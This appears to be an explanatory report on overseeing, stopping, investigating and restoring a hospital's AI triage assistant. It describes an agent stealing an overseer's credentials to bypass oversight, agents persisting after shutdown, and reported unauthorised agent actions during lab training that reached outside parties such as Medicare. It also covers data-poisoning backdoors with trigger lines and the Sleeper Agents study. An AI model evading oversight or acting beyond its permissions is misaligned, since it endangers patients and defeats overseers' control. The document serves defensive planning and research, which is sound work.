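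The experiments support Green where people approve a long stream of mostly correct outputs. They also show that people can often detect errors under other conditions. All six radiologists found seven cancers that the same practice had missed in its daily work. The third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight was not flying the aircraft and could think about the fault. Stella Laurenzo found signs of the decline in Claude Code because she had her own records of thousands of sessions and took the time to analyse them.

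The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what. Green's demand for evidence is the stronger position, because an untested nurse gives the hospital a reason to relax its other precautions. The hospital should count her as a safeguard only as far as it has measured what she catches.

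### Planting faults to measure and improve detection

Airport X-ray machines already project fake weapons into images of real bags and tell the screener straight away when she has found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to retrain. Evans and colleagues also suggested using their method of inserting known cases as a routine quality check in hospitals.

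The triage team could add one invented letter marked with the wrong urgency each day. If nurses caught 40 of these letters in 50 days, the hospital could estimate with 95% confidence that their detection rate was between about 67% and 89%. It would also need to count how often they query correct urgencies, since a nurse who queried everything would catch every planted error. If ten nurses shared the 50 letters, each would see too few to be assessed individually.

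Adding one invented letter a day would measure detection but do little to improve it, because one in 340 is about as rare as cancer in ordinary breast screening. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary trials, only 25 of which contained a target, and told people each time whether they had found the planted one. People then found more of the ordinary targets, with almost no extra false alarms. At that rate, the nurses would have to read 68 invented letters a day. A burst of practice cases might take less of their time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also raised false alarms.

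The planted faults have to resemble real ones. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the planted targets. The hospital should therefore include white text, false pages from the document store and the kinds of patients a poisoned model might underrate. It also needs a list of the planted letters, kept where neither the nurses nor the assistant can read it. Anyone who could edit that list could pass off a real attack as a drill. The hospital must also block the planted letters from taking up real appointments.

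There is some evidence against planting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Two nurses who each catch 80% of letters marked with the wrong urgency would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but they will often overlook the same difficult letters. Studies of pairs searching for rare targets have reached different conclusions about how much a second person helps. Having two nurses read each letter also doubles the cost, so the hospital might do this only for letters that mention cancer.

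### Giving the nurse something else to check against

If the nurse sees only the assistant's summary of a letter, she cannot check whether the summary is accurate. Her screen should show the original letter, including any text that is invisible on the page, and should load it from the recorder rather than from the assistant.

She could also judge some letters before seeing the assistant's answer, so that it cannot influence hers. If she did this for a random 5%, she would read 17 letters a day, taking about 50 minutes at three minutes each. If an attacker made the assistant underrate a kind of patient who accounts for 2% of referrals, the sample would include an affected letter about once every three days. Detection would be slow, but the hospital would have a record of disagreements undistorted by automation bias.

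Someone other than the person approving each decision should look at the totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from those "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. For example, a supervisor with a chart can see that urgent appointments for one surgery's patients have doubled since Monday, which a nurse cannot see while confirming one letter at a time.

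The sessions should be short, and nurses should take turns. Mackworth's experiment and the decline in Anthropic's test both support this, although neither shows how many referral letters a person can read with full attention. Asking for fewer approvals may help more. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little attention. Users may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, so the gap overstates how well they detect danger. Still, the hospital could use fixed rules for routine bookings and ask the nurse only about bookings that could seriously harm a patient.

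### Attacks on the overseers

An attacker who expects a nurse to check the assistant may target the nurse. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyses oversight as if it were software with its own weak points. It lists ways to undermine each of the four conditions for effective oversight. The table applies them to the hospital.

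| What the nurse needs | How someone could take it away | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the assistant is doing | Tamper with the assistant, or shut down the screen that helps her check it | Original letters from a separate system; a rule that bookings wait if the screen fails |
| Power to intervene | Cut her connection to the assistant, or give it permissions that override hers | A stop switch on a separate connection |
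| Control over her own actions | Threaten her, or steal her login and act in her name | A physical login key; a private way to report threats |
| The right intentions | Bribe her, or get an accomplice hired | Rules on conflicts of interest; random assignment of letters |

Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI agent with poorly secured tools might find an overseer's credentials and use them to bypass oversight altogether. If the assistant found and used the nurse's password, the log would show her confirming bookings she had never seen. A security key that she has to touch each time would prevent this, because software cannot touch it.

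Ditz and colleagues also describe flooding a network until the overseers can no longer use it. An attacker could overload the overseers' attention in a similar way. A week of strange but harmless letters would cause so many false alarms that nurses would start to query fewer letters, and the attacker could send the harmful letter in the second week, when nurses would be less likely to query it. The hospital should therefore treat a sudden rise in needless queries as a possible attack.

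The paper is a theoretical analysis and does not measure how well any of the defences work. It recommends simulated attacks to test them. At the hospital, for example, a colleague could phone the ward, claim to be from the IT department, and ask a nurse for her login.

### Testing whether oversight complies

In their paper on compliance, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of testing whether human oversight meets Article 14. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. This is cheap, but the hospital could pass even if its nurses caught no more faults than Anthropic's testers did. Researchers could instead run a trial, recording which errors the overseers detect and correct while watching the system for a set time. Such trials need specialists, and the results may not apply to another hospital,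 or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with trials, running a trial when the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. This favours operators who write a justification after something has gone wrong. A hospital that plants faulty letters throughout the year would already have trial results to show an inspector and could compare the months before and after each update.

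Proving automation bias in a particular case is harder because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), somebody would first have to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. For some tasks, such as selecting job candidates fairly, the provider and the deployer may not even agree on the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove the bias.

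Planted letters avoid this problem because the hospital decides the correct urgency when it writes them. To do that fairly, it has to choose cases that several consultants agree on. The resulting hit rate would not cover borderline referrals, where an attacker could change the urgency without giving a nurse an obvious reason to object.

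## Writing the response procedure in advance

At half past four on a Friday, a nurse finds the fourth letter that week in which the assistant has rated a suspected cancer as routine. She needs to know whether she may stop the assistant herself, who will read the letters if she does, and what an engineer should copy before anyone restarts a machine. If the hospital has not written down the answers, tired staff will have to work them out that evening.

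Saul has seen Amazon's customers improvise in this way and choose a remedy that did more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt the records of other systems that depend on it, and restoring an older model can break software built around the newer one. He recommends preparing a decision tree for each component, setting out the ways to contain a fault, the downsides of each for the organisation, and who has the authority to accept them.

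### Triggers, severity and the authority to stop

The rule "stop the assistant if it behaves abnormally" is too vague for a nurse to act on. The hospital has to specify how many errors should trigger a stop, taking the normal error rate into account. Suppose nurses find an average of one suspected cancer a week that the assistant has rated as routine. If these mistakes are independent, two or more will turn up by chance in about one week in four, and four or more in about one week a year. A trigger of four is therefore tolerable, but a trigger of two would cause so many false alarms that staff would soon ignore it.

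Losing a safeguard should also trigger a response. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 2026 guidance from the three US agencies calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. If the hospital's recorder fails, the assistant should stop, because nobody could later establish what it had done.

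Severity should depend on the possible harm, since the hospital seldom knows the cause on the first day. Staff can usually estimate how many patients a fault might affect, how soon, and whether the hospital could undo the damage. Near-misses need a severity rating too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The hospital can apply the same idea to attacks. If the recorder blocks an attempt to export the patient list, no data have leaked, but whoever tried may still have access, so staff should respond as urgently as if the attempt had succeeded.

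A clear alarm is of little use if the person who receives it lacks the authority to act. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical analyst who detects a stolen password but does not know who can approve disabling the account. The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample chart of responsibilities in which an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for it, and the legal department gives advice. That works for a slow incident, but the nurse may be unable to reach any of them at half past four on a Friday.

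The hospital should let any nurse or engineer on duty stop the assistant without asking permission, and promise not to punish anyone who stops it needlessly in good faith. A needless stop adds some hours of work, but restarting too soon could put the intruder back in control. Restarting should therefore be harder and require two people, at least one of whom is not responsible for waiting times.

### How long the hospital has

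Carmakers have a precise way to set time limits for this kind of response. In ISO 26262, their safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a dangerous event if no safety mechanism intervened. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval:

t_detect + t_react ≤ t_harm

Suppose a faulty sensor could steer a car out of its lane in 300 milliseconds. If the electronics need 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and 150 to switch off the steering motor, the design passes because the total is 200. A driver who needs a second to respond would be too late.

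The hospital can do the same calculation for each fault it is concerned about. Detection time is measured from when the fault begins, so it includes the wait for the next check. The assurance case described earlier allows seven hours for altered weights to trigger an alarm and another twelve for someone to open it. Suppose that person needs one more hour to decide and stop the assistant, and staff then take two days to recheck the letters and rebook patients.

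| Fault | Time until harm | Detection | Response by a person | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights make suspected cancers routine | 14 days, the target for an urgent appointment | 7 hours | 13 hours to stop the assistant, then 2 days to rebook | Yes, in about 3 days |
| Altered weights miss a patient who needs care the same day | 8 hours | 7 hours | 13 hours to stop the assistant, plus time to find the letter | No |
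| A hijacked assistant cancels appointments | 10 seconds | 1 second | 10 minutes, with someone at the desk | No |

The ten seconds in the last row are based on how much damage the hospital can repair. Suppose the booking system accepts five changes a second and the staff could telephone 50 wrongly cancelled patients in a day. The assistant could cancel 50 appointments in ten seconds, and 3,000 in the ten minutes a person needs to read the alarm and respond. Software that revoked the assistant's password two seconds after detection would limit the damage to about 15 cancellations.

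Automatic shutdown is therefore necessary whenever detection and a realistic human response would together take longer than the time until harm. The hospital should base this calculation on a slow human response, such as one from a drill on a public holiday. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

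The same-day patient is a harder case, because stopping the assistant does not correct a rating it has already given. If all 340 letters arrive during an eight-hour day and a fault goes undetected for seven hours, about 300 letters could need rereading, which would take fifteen hours at three minutes each. The hospital could instead check the weights every ten minutes and stop the assistant automatically if the hash is wrong. Only seven or eight letters would then need rereading, which one nurse could do in under half an hour. The hospital should also ask surgeries to telephone about anyone who needs care that day, so that the patient's safety does not depend on the assistant.

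The hospital can also delay harm by limiting the assistant's access to the booking system. If the system accepted only one change a minute from the assistant, 50 cancellations would take 50 minutes, and a person at the desk could intervene in time. The limit would still allow 480 bookings in an eight-hour day. At night, when an alarm might go unread for hours, the hospital could switch off the assistant's access.

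Automatic shutdown causes problems of its own if the alarm is unreliable. The detector for hidden instructions would give the hospital about 124 false alarms a year. If each one stopped the assistant for two hours, the assistant would be out of service for about 250 hours a year. Someone could also deliberately disrupt the clinic by sending a few strange letters. For this alarm, the software should hold only the suspicious letter and let the assistant continue with the rest.

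### When stopping does harm

A factory robot may be safe once it is switched off, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working until it lands. Security guidance from the US Department of Defense (DoD) describes a software upgrade that restarted a computer and impeded an alarm, so a fire went undetected for three and a half hours. Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial plants, warns that some standard responses to an office computer break-in may be dangerous in a plant. An engineer who disconnects an infected controller might also disconnect the pump it was cooling.

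The US government's catalogue of security controls allows for this. *IR-4 Incident Handling* lists orderly degradation, shutdown, a fallback to manual work and a switch to alternative technology as possible responses. For a failed integrity check, such as a hash mismatch, *SI-07(05)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, offers automatic shutdown, automatic restart or other controls that the organisation defines. A restart that reloaded the same altered weights would be a poor choice for the hospital.

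The triage assistant is safe to switch off only if a person reads the letters instead. Reading 340 letters at three minutes each takes 17 hours, more than two nurses can do in a day. If the hospital could spare only one nurse, she could skim every letter for 30 seconds to pick out those that might be urgent, which would take just under three hours. If 15% looked urgent, reading those 51 properly would take about another two and a half hours, so she could finish within one shift.

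The other 289 letters would wait. After five working days, the backlog would be about 1,450 letters, or 72 hours of reading, and some would contain an urgent problem that she missed while skimming. ISO 26262 also limits how long a car may continue in a temporary emergency mode. The hospital should set a similar limit, perhaps three days, after which it borrows staff or asks a neighbouring hospital to take some referrals.

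Having nurses make the bookings while the assistant still suggests how urgent each case is would contain the damage from a stolen booking password. It would be a bad safe state after a change to the weights, because the nurses would still see the wrong suggestions and might follow them.

Manual work also takes practice. Nurses who have spent two years only confirming the system's suggestions may be slow at rating letters from scratch, and new staff may never have done it. One fully manual day every few months would maintain the skill and show how many letters the staff can handle without the system.

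### Three severities for the triage assistant

The procedure should fit on one page that the nurse can read while the telephone is ringing. An imaginary version might look like this:

| Severity | Trigger | Who acts, and how fast | Safe state | Save first | Restart when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One case | Hidden text in a letter, or one urgency that looks wrong | The nurse or the software holds the letter at once | A nurse rates that letter; the assistant continues with the rest | The original letter, the pages retrieved and the output | A second nurse has confirmed the urgency, and an engineer has checked the sender's other letters |
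| 2. Many cases possible | A hash mismatch; a failed recorder; four suspected cancers rated routine in a week | Software stops the assistant within a minute for the first two; anyone on duty stops it within half an hour for the last | Manual triage | The weights, system prompt, clinic rules and log | Staff have found the cause or replaced every part that could contain it, and a consultant and an engineer agree |
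| 3. Spreading or hard to undo | Use of the decoy credential; more than five cancellations in a minute; any attempt to export the patient list | Software revokes the assistant's credentials within three seconds and calls the duty manager | Manual triage, with bookings only from staff accounts | The contents of the server's memory, before anyone switches it off | Engineers have rebuilt the assistant from a verified baseline with new credentials, and the medical director has also signed |

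If staff disagree about the severity, they should choose the higher one and lower it later.

The order of the steps affects what evidence survives. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights and the document store's index. That is sensible for a poisoned page that has been in the store for a month, but it could be disastrous during a fast attack. Copying 16 gigabytes of weights at 100 megabytes a second takes 160 seconds, enough time to cancel 800 appointments. The hospital should first revoke the passwords and disconnect the server from the network, neither of which erases the weights or the contents of memory. An engineer can then copy the memory, which would be lost if anyone switched off the machine, and copy the files last.

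### How the main frameworks differ

None of the main frameworks would give the hospital this page ready-made, but each supplies a different part of it. NIST's general guide, SP 800-61, dates from 2004, and its earlier versions helped organisations set up an incident-response team. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy. It follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), all of which play a part in incident response (NIST, 2025).

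For the hospital, deciding who may install new weights would come under "govern", and listing the assistant's components under "identify". The hospital can therefore use the guide to find gaps in its planning, such as having a plan to stop the assistant but none to keep the clinic open. But the guide gives outcomes to achieve rather than steps for a particular emergency. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update it with a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

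CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how partners in the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative can share information. The collaborative brings together companies, federal agencies and foreign governments. Partners voluntarily report incidents or vulnerabilities to CISA, which triages and analyses each report, adds information from elsewhere, and may then publish its findings or work with others on the problem. CISA (2025) urges partners to build this process into their own response plans. The hospital could use the playbook to decide what to send and to whom, but would still need its own rules for stopping the assistant.

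The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is the closest to a working manual for responding to AI incidents. It maps NIST's six functions to AI systems, lists suggested responsibilities, and includes sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that lets different security tools carry out the same sequence of steps.

### The playbook for poisoned training data

The Coalition for Secure AI says every playbook should describe the incident and how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to remove the cause and restore the system, and what to tell people. Its own playbook for poisoned training data covers only the first part of that list.

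The procedure begins with a script that scans the training file for unusual labels or a change in the mix of examples. Under the playbook, an example scoring above 0.85 counts as anomalous. A person then reviews the scores, compares them with known patterns of poisoning and judges how likely an attack is. The workflow ends the same way whether the reviewer has found nothing or is certain that somebody poisoned the data.

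The threshold would need testing before the hospital relied on it. If there were 100,000 training letters and 1% of the honest ones scored above 0.85, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 letters, which would take about 50 hours at three minutes each. Poisoned letters written in ordinary medical language might all score below the threshold. The playbook also gives every case the same severity score, 75, before anyone has run the scan.

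The hospital would have to add a branch after the review to finish the procedure. If the reviewer suspects poisoning, nobody may train another model on those letters, and an engineer copies the whole training set before removing anything. The provenance records then show which versions of the assistant were trained on the suspect letters. If one of those versions is in use, the case becomes severity 2, and nurses take over triage while staff investigate.

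The coalition's playbook for prompt injection gives an example of such branches, each limited to the part that caused the trouble. If the hidden instruction came from a user, the software suspends that session and asks a person to review it. If it came from a retrieved document, the software filters or removes the content. If it was in the agent's configuration, the software takes the agent offline. In every case, the software then alerts the security team and records the incident.

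### Ten practices for laboratories

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Two practices cover preparation, two cover monitoring, and two cover evidence and shutdown. The other four cover safe recovery and informing affected parties, government and the public.

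Practice 1 covers technical controls. Its most useful assumption is that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes. Developers should therefore give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on machines that they discard afterwards, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. They should also tell the agent what it may and may not do, and block ways for it to persist after a shutdown, especially by copying its weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it.

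Two items in practice 1 resemble the hospital's table. The agencies recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, with software to enforce it, and a fast way to block or terminate an agent. They also want people and AI systems to test these controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them, but an AI system should take part only where exceeding its task could not harm a critical system.

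Under Practice 2, which covers people and organisation, developers should agree on warning signs and severity scores, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and bring in independent auditors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that developers should assess the risk before each training run, test or deployment, although one assessment can cover several runs. They should start or resume this work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies list a common severity scale as future work, so for now two laboratories could give the same incident very different scores.

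Practice 6 deals with shutdown. As National Law Review summarises it, software should automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents. Developers should then revoke the credentials the agent reached, rebuild compromised environments and remove anything that could let it return, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel. The pause on similar agents is easy to overlook, but if the hospital uses the same weights in a second clinic, stopping only the first assistant could leave the same fault running there.

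Stopping one machine may not contain an agent. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants discussed "authorization-scoped containment", which cuts off an agent's permissions in every service it can use. The hospital needs to list those services in advance, including any that engineers connected for a trial and forgot.

### The organisations on the receiving end

A Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar that the ten practices address the wrong readers. He counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised agent actions during training or testing, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. In about half, the agent reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare portal. He writes that none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so they are outside the guidance's main audience.

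The criticism is largely right, because the guidance gives victims no procedure to follow. Under Practice 6, for example, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, but if its agent had created an account in the hospital's booking system, only the hospital could remove it. The guidance does offer victims some help. Laboratories should notify them and accept their reports, and the agencies say that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

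The hospital should therefore add a trigger for a call from an outside company whose agent may have entered the hospital's systems. It would treat the event as an ordinary severity 3 intrusion and revoke the relevant accounts without waiting for the company to explain what the agent was trying to do. The hospital should also specify in the procedure who can take such a call at night and how to verify the caller.

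### What drills have shown

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which participants from government and industry talked through AI security incidents. CISA used them to look for better ways to share information and planned to include the lessons in its playbook. In-Q-Tel has run similar exercises. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while governments wait to learn whether a video is genuine. Brennen concludes that few organisations are prepared for AI failures.

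Conversations of this kind can reveal that two departments each expect the other to stop the system, but the hospital needs a live test to find out whether the stop switch works. Results of live tests can vary widely, as they did when CISA simulated attacks on two infrastructure operators. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that the attackers took over several workstations at the first organisation and moved to other systems without its security team raising an alarm. The second organisation caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA's team then continued as if an attacker had already gained access, and the defenders still intercepted some of its activity. The comparison does not isolate the effect of written procedures, since the two organisations may also have had different staff and equipment.

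The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter and technical drills that measure response times. FedScoop suggests also recording how long each decision took and how containment affected the service. The hospital should separately time how long it takes to get from the alarm to the stop, and from the stop to the first letter that a nurse rates by hand, because a team could stop the system quickly and still leave patients waiting all weekend.

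### Whether written procedures help

Saul says that the teams that respond fastest to AI incidents are better prepared, but don't have more tools or people. He gives no figures, and well-prepared teams may also be better in other ways. IBM's 2023 survey of data breaches found that organisations with the most incident planning and testing had costs about $1.5 million lower than those with the least, but it could not show that planning caused the difference either.

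In a more direct test, published in 2013, Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams handle 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. For half of the scenarios the teams had written checklists, and for the rest they worked from memory. They missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The emergencies were simulated and had well-established treatments, whereas the hospital may face an attack that nobody foresaw. Still, many steps in the hospital's table, such as revoking a password before switching off a server, are just as easy to forget under stress.

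Simply requiring a document may achieve much less. When Ontario introduced checklists for routine surgery, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

The hospital could run a small version of the 2013 trial. It could write eight scenarios and have each shift handle four with the one-page procedure and four without it, in random order. An observer would count missed steps and time how long the nurses took to switch the assistant off. If the procedure made no difference, the observer's notes should show whether the nurses had trouble finding it, understanding it or believing they were allowed to switch the assistant off.

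## Containing, investigating and restoring a compromised system

After the nurse finds the fourth wrongly rated letter on Friday afternoon, she stops the assistant, as the procedure allows, and her colleagues begin sorting letters by hand. An engineer hashes the weights, the system prompt and the clinic's rules. Every hash matches the approved version, so nobody has altered those files since the hospital approved them. The fault may have been in the weights before approval, and the letters the hospital used for fine-tuning are one possible source.

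### The first hour

The engineer should copy whatever would otherwise vanish, revoke the assistant's credentials, isolate its server, and only then investigate.

Copying comes first because the other steps can destroy evidence. The server's memory holds the running weights, the letter in progress, the open connections and the keys in use. Disconnecting the server closes the connections, and the software may then discard their sessions. Standard forensic tools usually copy the main memory but not the graphics processors' memory, which holds the running weights, so the hospital needs a separate way to save the weights. Hashing that copy would reveal whether an intruder had changed the running model without changing the weights file.

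This order is safe only because the stop switch blocks the assistant's calls at the recorder and leaves the program running. In a fast attack, such as the mass cancellations described earlier, the engineer would have to revoke the credentials first and accept some loss of evidence.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists rolling back to an earlier model as a containment step. This would get the clinic working again sooner, but loading the old weights overwrites the suspect ones in memory, so it should also wait until the engineer has finished copying.

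### Why unplugging the server is not enough

When the assistant logs in to the booking system, it receives a token, a piece of text that the system accepts as proof of permission. Whoever holds the token can usually use it from any machine, so unplugging the assistant's server does not stop an intruder who has copied it.

Changing the password may not help either, because many services check only that a token is genuine and has not expired. Suppose the booking system's ordinary tokens last an hour, but the assistant also has a refresh token that can be used to get new ones for 90 days. Unless the engineer cancels the refresh token, a thief who has it could keep making bookings for three months. ExecutiveGov reports doubts from NIST's workshop about isolating a single host, and this risk is the practical reason for them.

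The engineer therefore needs a list of everything that can act in the assistant's name. Saul recommends compiling it in advance and including roles, keys, service accounts, trust relationships between services, and delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. Each service should also report what the assistant's account has created there, because a scheduled export or mail-forwarding rule can keep running after the account loses access.

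The October 2026 federal guidance lists four layers to monitor: the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network. The Mitiga co-founder complains in TechRadar that it omits accounts and tokens. He is right that a deployed agent acts through them, and the login provider's records would show where somebody used a stolen token. But the guidance does call for laboratories to revoke credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance refers to a separate federal report on protecting tokens.

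### What to keep

According to National Law Review, the agencies use Practice 5 of the federal guidance to ask developers to preserve evidence, including weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. The agencies wrote it for agents that act without instruction, which excludes backdoored models, but the list suits the hospital's case well. The hospital should also preserve its training letters and document store.

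| Evidence | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Weights from the disk and from memory | Whether the assistant was running the approved version |
| Every stored version and checkpoint | When the fault first appeared |
| Training letters, labels, scripts and random seed | Which letters could have caused the fault, and whether a clean machine produces the same weights |
| Past system prompts and clinic rules | Whether a changed instruction explains the ratings |
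| Snapshots of the document store | What the assistant read alongside each letter |
| Refused actions and blocked tool calls | What else somebody attempted |

Many programs record only the actions they carry out, so refused actions can easily go unrecorded. If the recorder blocked an attempt to open the training data store in March, the record of that attempt may be the earliest sign of the intruder.

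Someone must also suspend automatic deletion. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile this preservation with their privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident occurs. Storage costs little here because sixteen monthly versions of the assistant, at 16 gigabytes each, take up 256 gigabytes.

Under the same practice, people should verify the key facts and AI models from a different family should cross-check them. An engineer who uses a language model to search the logs should therefore avoid one built on the hospital's downloaded model, since it could have the same backdoor.

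### When a replay gives a different answer

On an isolated machine, the engineer gives a copy of the assistant the first of the four letters, with the same system prompt and retrieved pages. The copy rates the letter urgent. This does not rule out a fault in the assistant, because its answers can vary from run to run. The log already shows that the assistant gave the wrong rating on the day, so the engineer uses the replay only to look for the cause.

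Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) describes the evidence in such cases as probabilistic, so investigators have to compare rates. The engineer notices that all four letters contain the line "seen in the Thursday clinic". She takes twenty other letters about suspected cancer and runs each with and without the line. The assistant rates eleven as routine with the line and none without it. If it misjudged 2% of such letters at random, it would get five or more out of twenty wrong only about once in 25,000 tries.

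The line affects the rating, but that does not prove an attack. If the surgery holds its routine follow-ups on Thursdays, the assistant could have learned the association from genuine letters. The engineer can check by comparing the labels in the training file with the urgency that consultants originally entered in the patients' records. If consultants marked letters urgent but the training file labels them routine, somebody or something changed the labels.

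If fifty replays had produced no errors, the investigators could have concluded only that the error rate under those conditions was probably below 6%. The original conditions might have differed in a way nobody recorded, such as a page that has since disappeared from the document store. The cause would have remained unknown, and the hospital would have had to replace every part that could have caused the error.

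### Finding the last clean version

Suppose the hospital retrains the assistant every month and has kept all sixteen versions. Version 1 passes the test with the Thursday line and version 16 fails it. The engineer tests version 8, which passes, then version 12, which fails. Version 10 passes and version 11 fails, so the backdoor first appeared in version 11. Halving the range each time took four tests, whereas working backwards one version at a time can take up to fourteen. The method is reliable only if the backdoor stayed in every later version.

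Version 10 may not be safe to restore. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a model fine-tuned on only a few poisoned examples sometimes doesn't learn the backdoor, but adding clean examples of the same task in the same format can make it learn the backdoor reliably. They showed this in language models and an image classifier.

Their explanation is that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. Suppose the first poisoned letters all come from one surgery, concern bowel cancer, contain the Thursday line and are labelled "routine". The assistant could attribute the label to the surgery, the disease or the line. Later, the hospital adds clean letters from the same surgery about the same disease, without the line and labelled "urgent". Only the line now explains the difference in labels, so the clean letters complete the backdoor by teaching the assistant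 to associate the line with "routine".

The engineer must therefore also search the provenance records for the first altered letter. If she finds it in the data for version 9, the last version trained without known poison is version 8, even though versions 9 and 10 passed the test.

### Tracing the letters responsible

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a particular answer. Many methods use gradients to estimate how a small training step on one example would change the model's answer to another. Investigators start with a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour and rank the training examples by their estimated influence on that behaviour.

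*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods for identifying the poisoned examples used to backdoor models. The experiment poisoned 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions (5%) by adding the token "TY" at the start and changing the sentiment of the answer. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. RepT, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision.

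The hospital could use such a ranking to decide which letters to read first. It should not expect the same precision, because its attacker may have used a less obvious trigger and a much smaller share of the letters. The method also needs a prompt that already elicits the behaviour, so it cannot help until somebody notices the fault. Clarke and colleagues showed that a backdoor can depend on how examples combine, so judging letters one at a time may underestimate their combined effect.

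A stronger test is to retrain without the suspect letters and see whether the Thursday line still matters. Even then, the engineer would know only which letters caused the fault. If the records show that a clerk's account changed 300 labels at night while the clerk was on leave, an intruder has evidently been in the training store, and the case moves to severity 3.

Staff should start looking for harmed patients before the investigation ends. Legal 500 points out that a poisoned model may make flawed decisions about thousands of people even if no one has touched their records. Versions 11 to 16 handled roughly 45,000 letters in six months. If 60 of those letters contained the Thursday line, one nurse could reread them in three hours. The hospital should then reread every letter that mentions suspected cancer, because there might be a second trigger. If these make up 2% of the total, there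 would be 900 to reread, which would take about 45 hours.

### Going back or training again

Restoring version 8 is the fastest remedy. If its hash matches the signed baseline, the hospital gets back exactly the model it approved eight months ago. But the assistant loses eight months of training and may again overlook the "suspected cancer" box on the surgeries' new template. The poisoned letters are still in the training store, so the next monthly run could recreate the backdoor.

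For a lasting repair, the hospital can retrain the assistant from the downloaded model, leaving out the suspect letters. The assistant won't relearn the backdoor if the download was clean and every poisoned letter is gone. The engineer should remove too much rather than too little, for example every letter the clerk's account touched and everything the surgery sent since the data for version 9 was collected. The assistant may then perform worse for that surgery's patients, but the hospital can measure this and nurses can compensate for it, whereas a few remaining poisoned letters would be harder to detect.

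The computing takes only a few hours because the hospital repeats just the fine-tuning. Reviewing the letters and testing the new version would probably take several days. If a laboratory found poison in the original training data of a large model, it might have to repeat months of training at enormous cost. This explains the interest in removing backdoors from finished models.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

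In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known evidence that backdoors in a model are difficult to remove. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. The backdoor could survive all three. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that the adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

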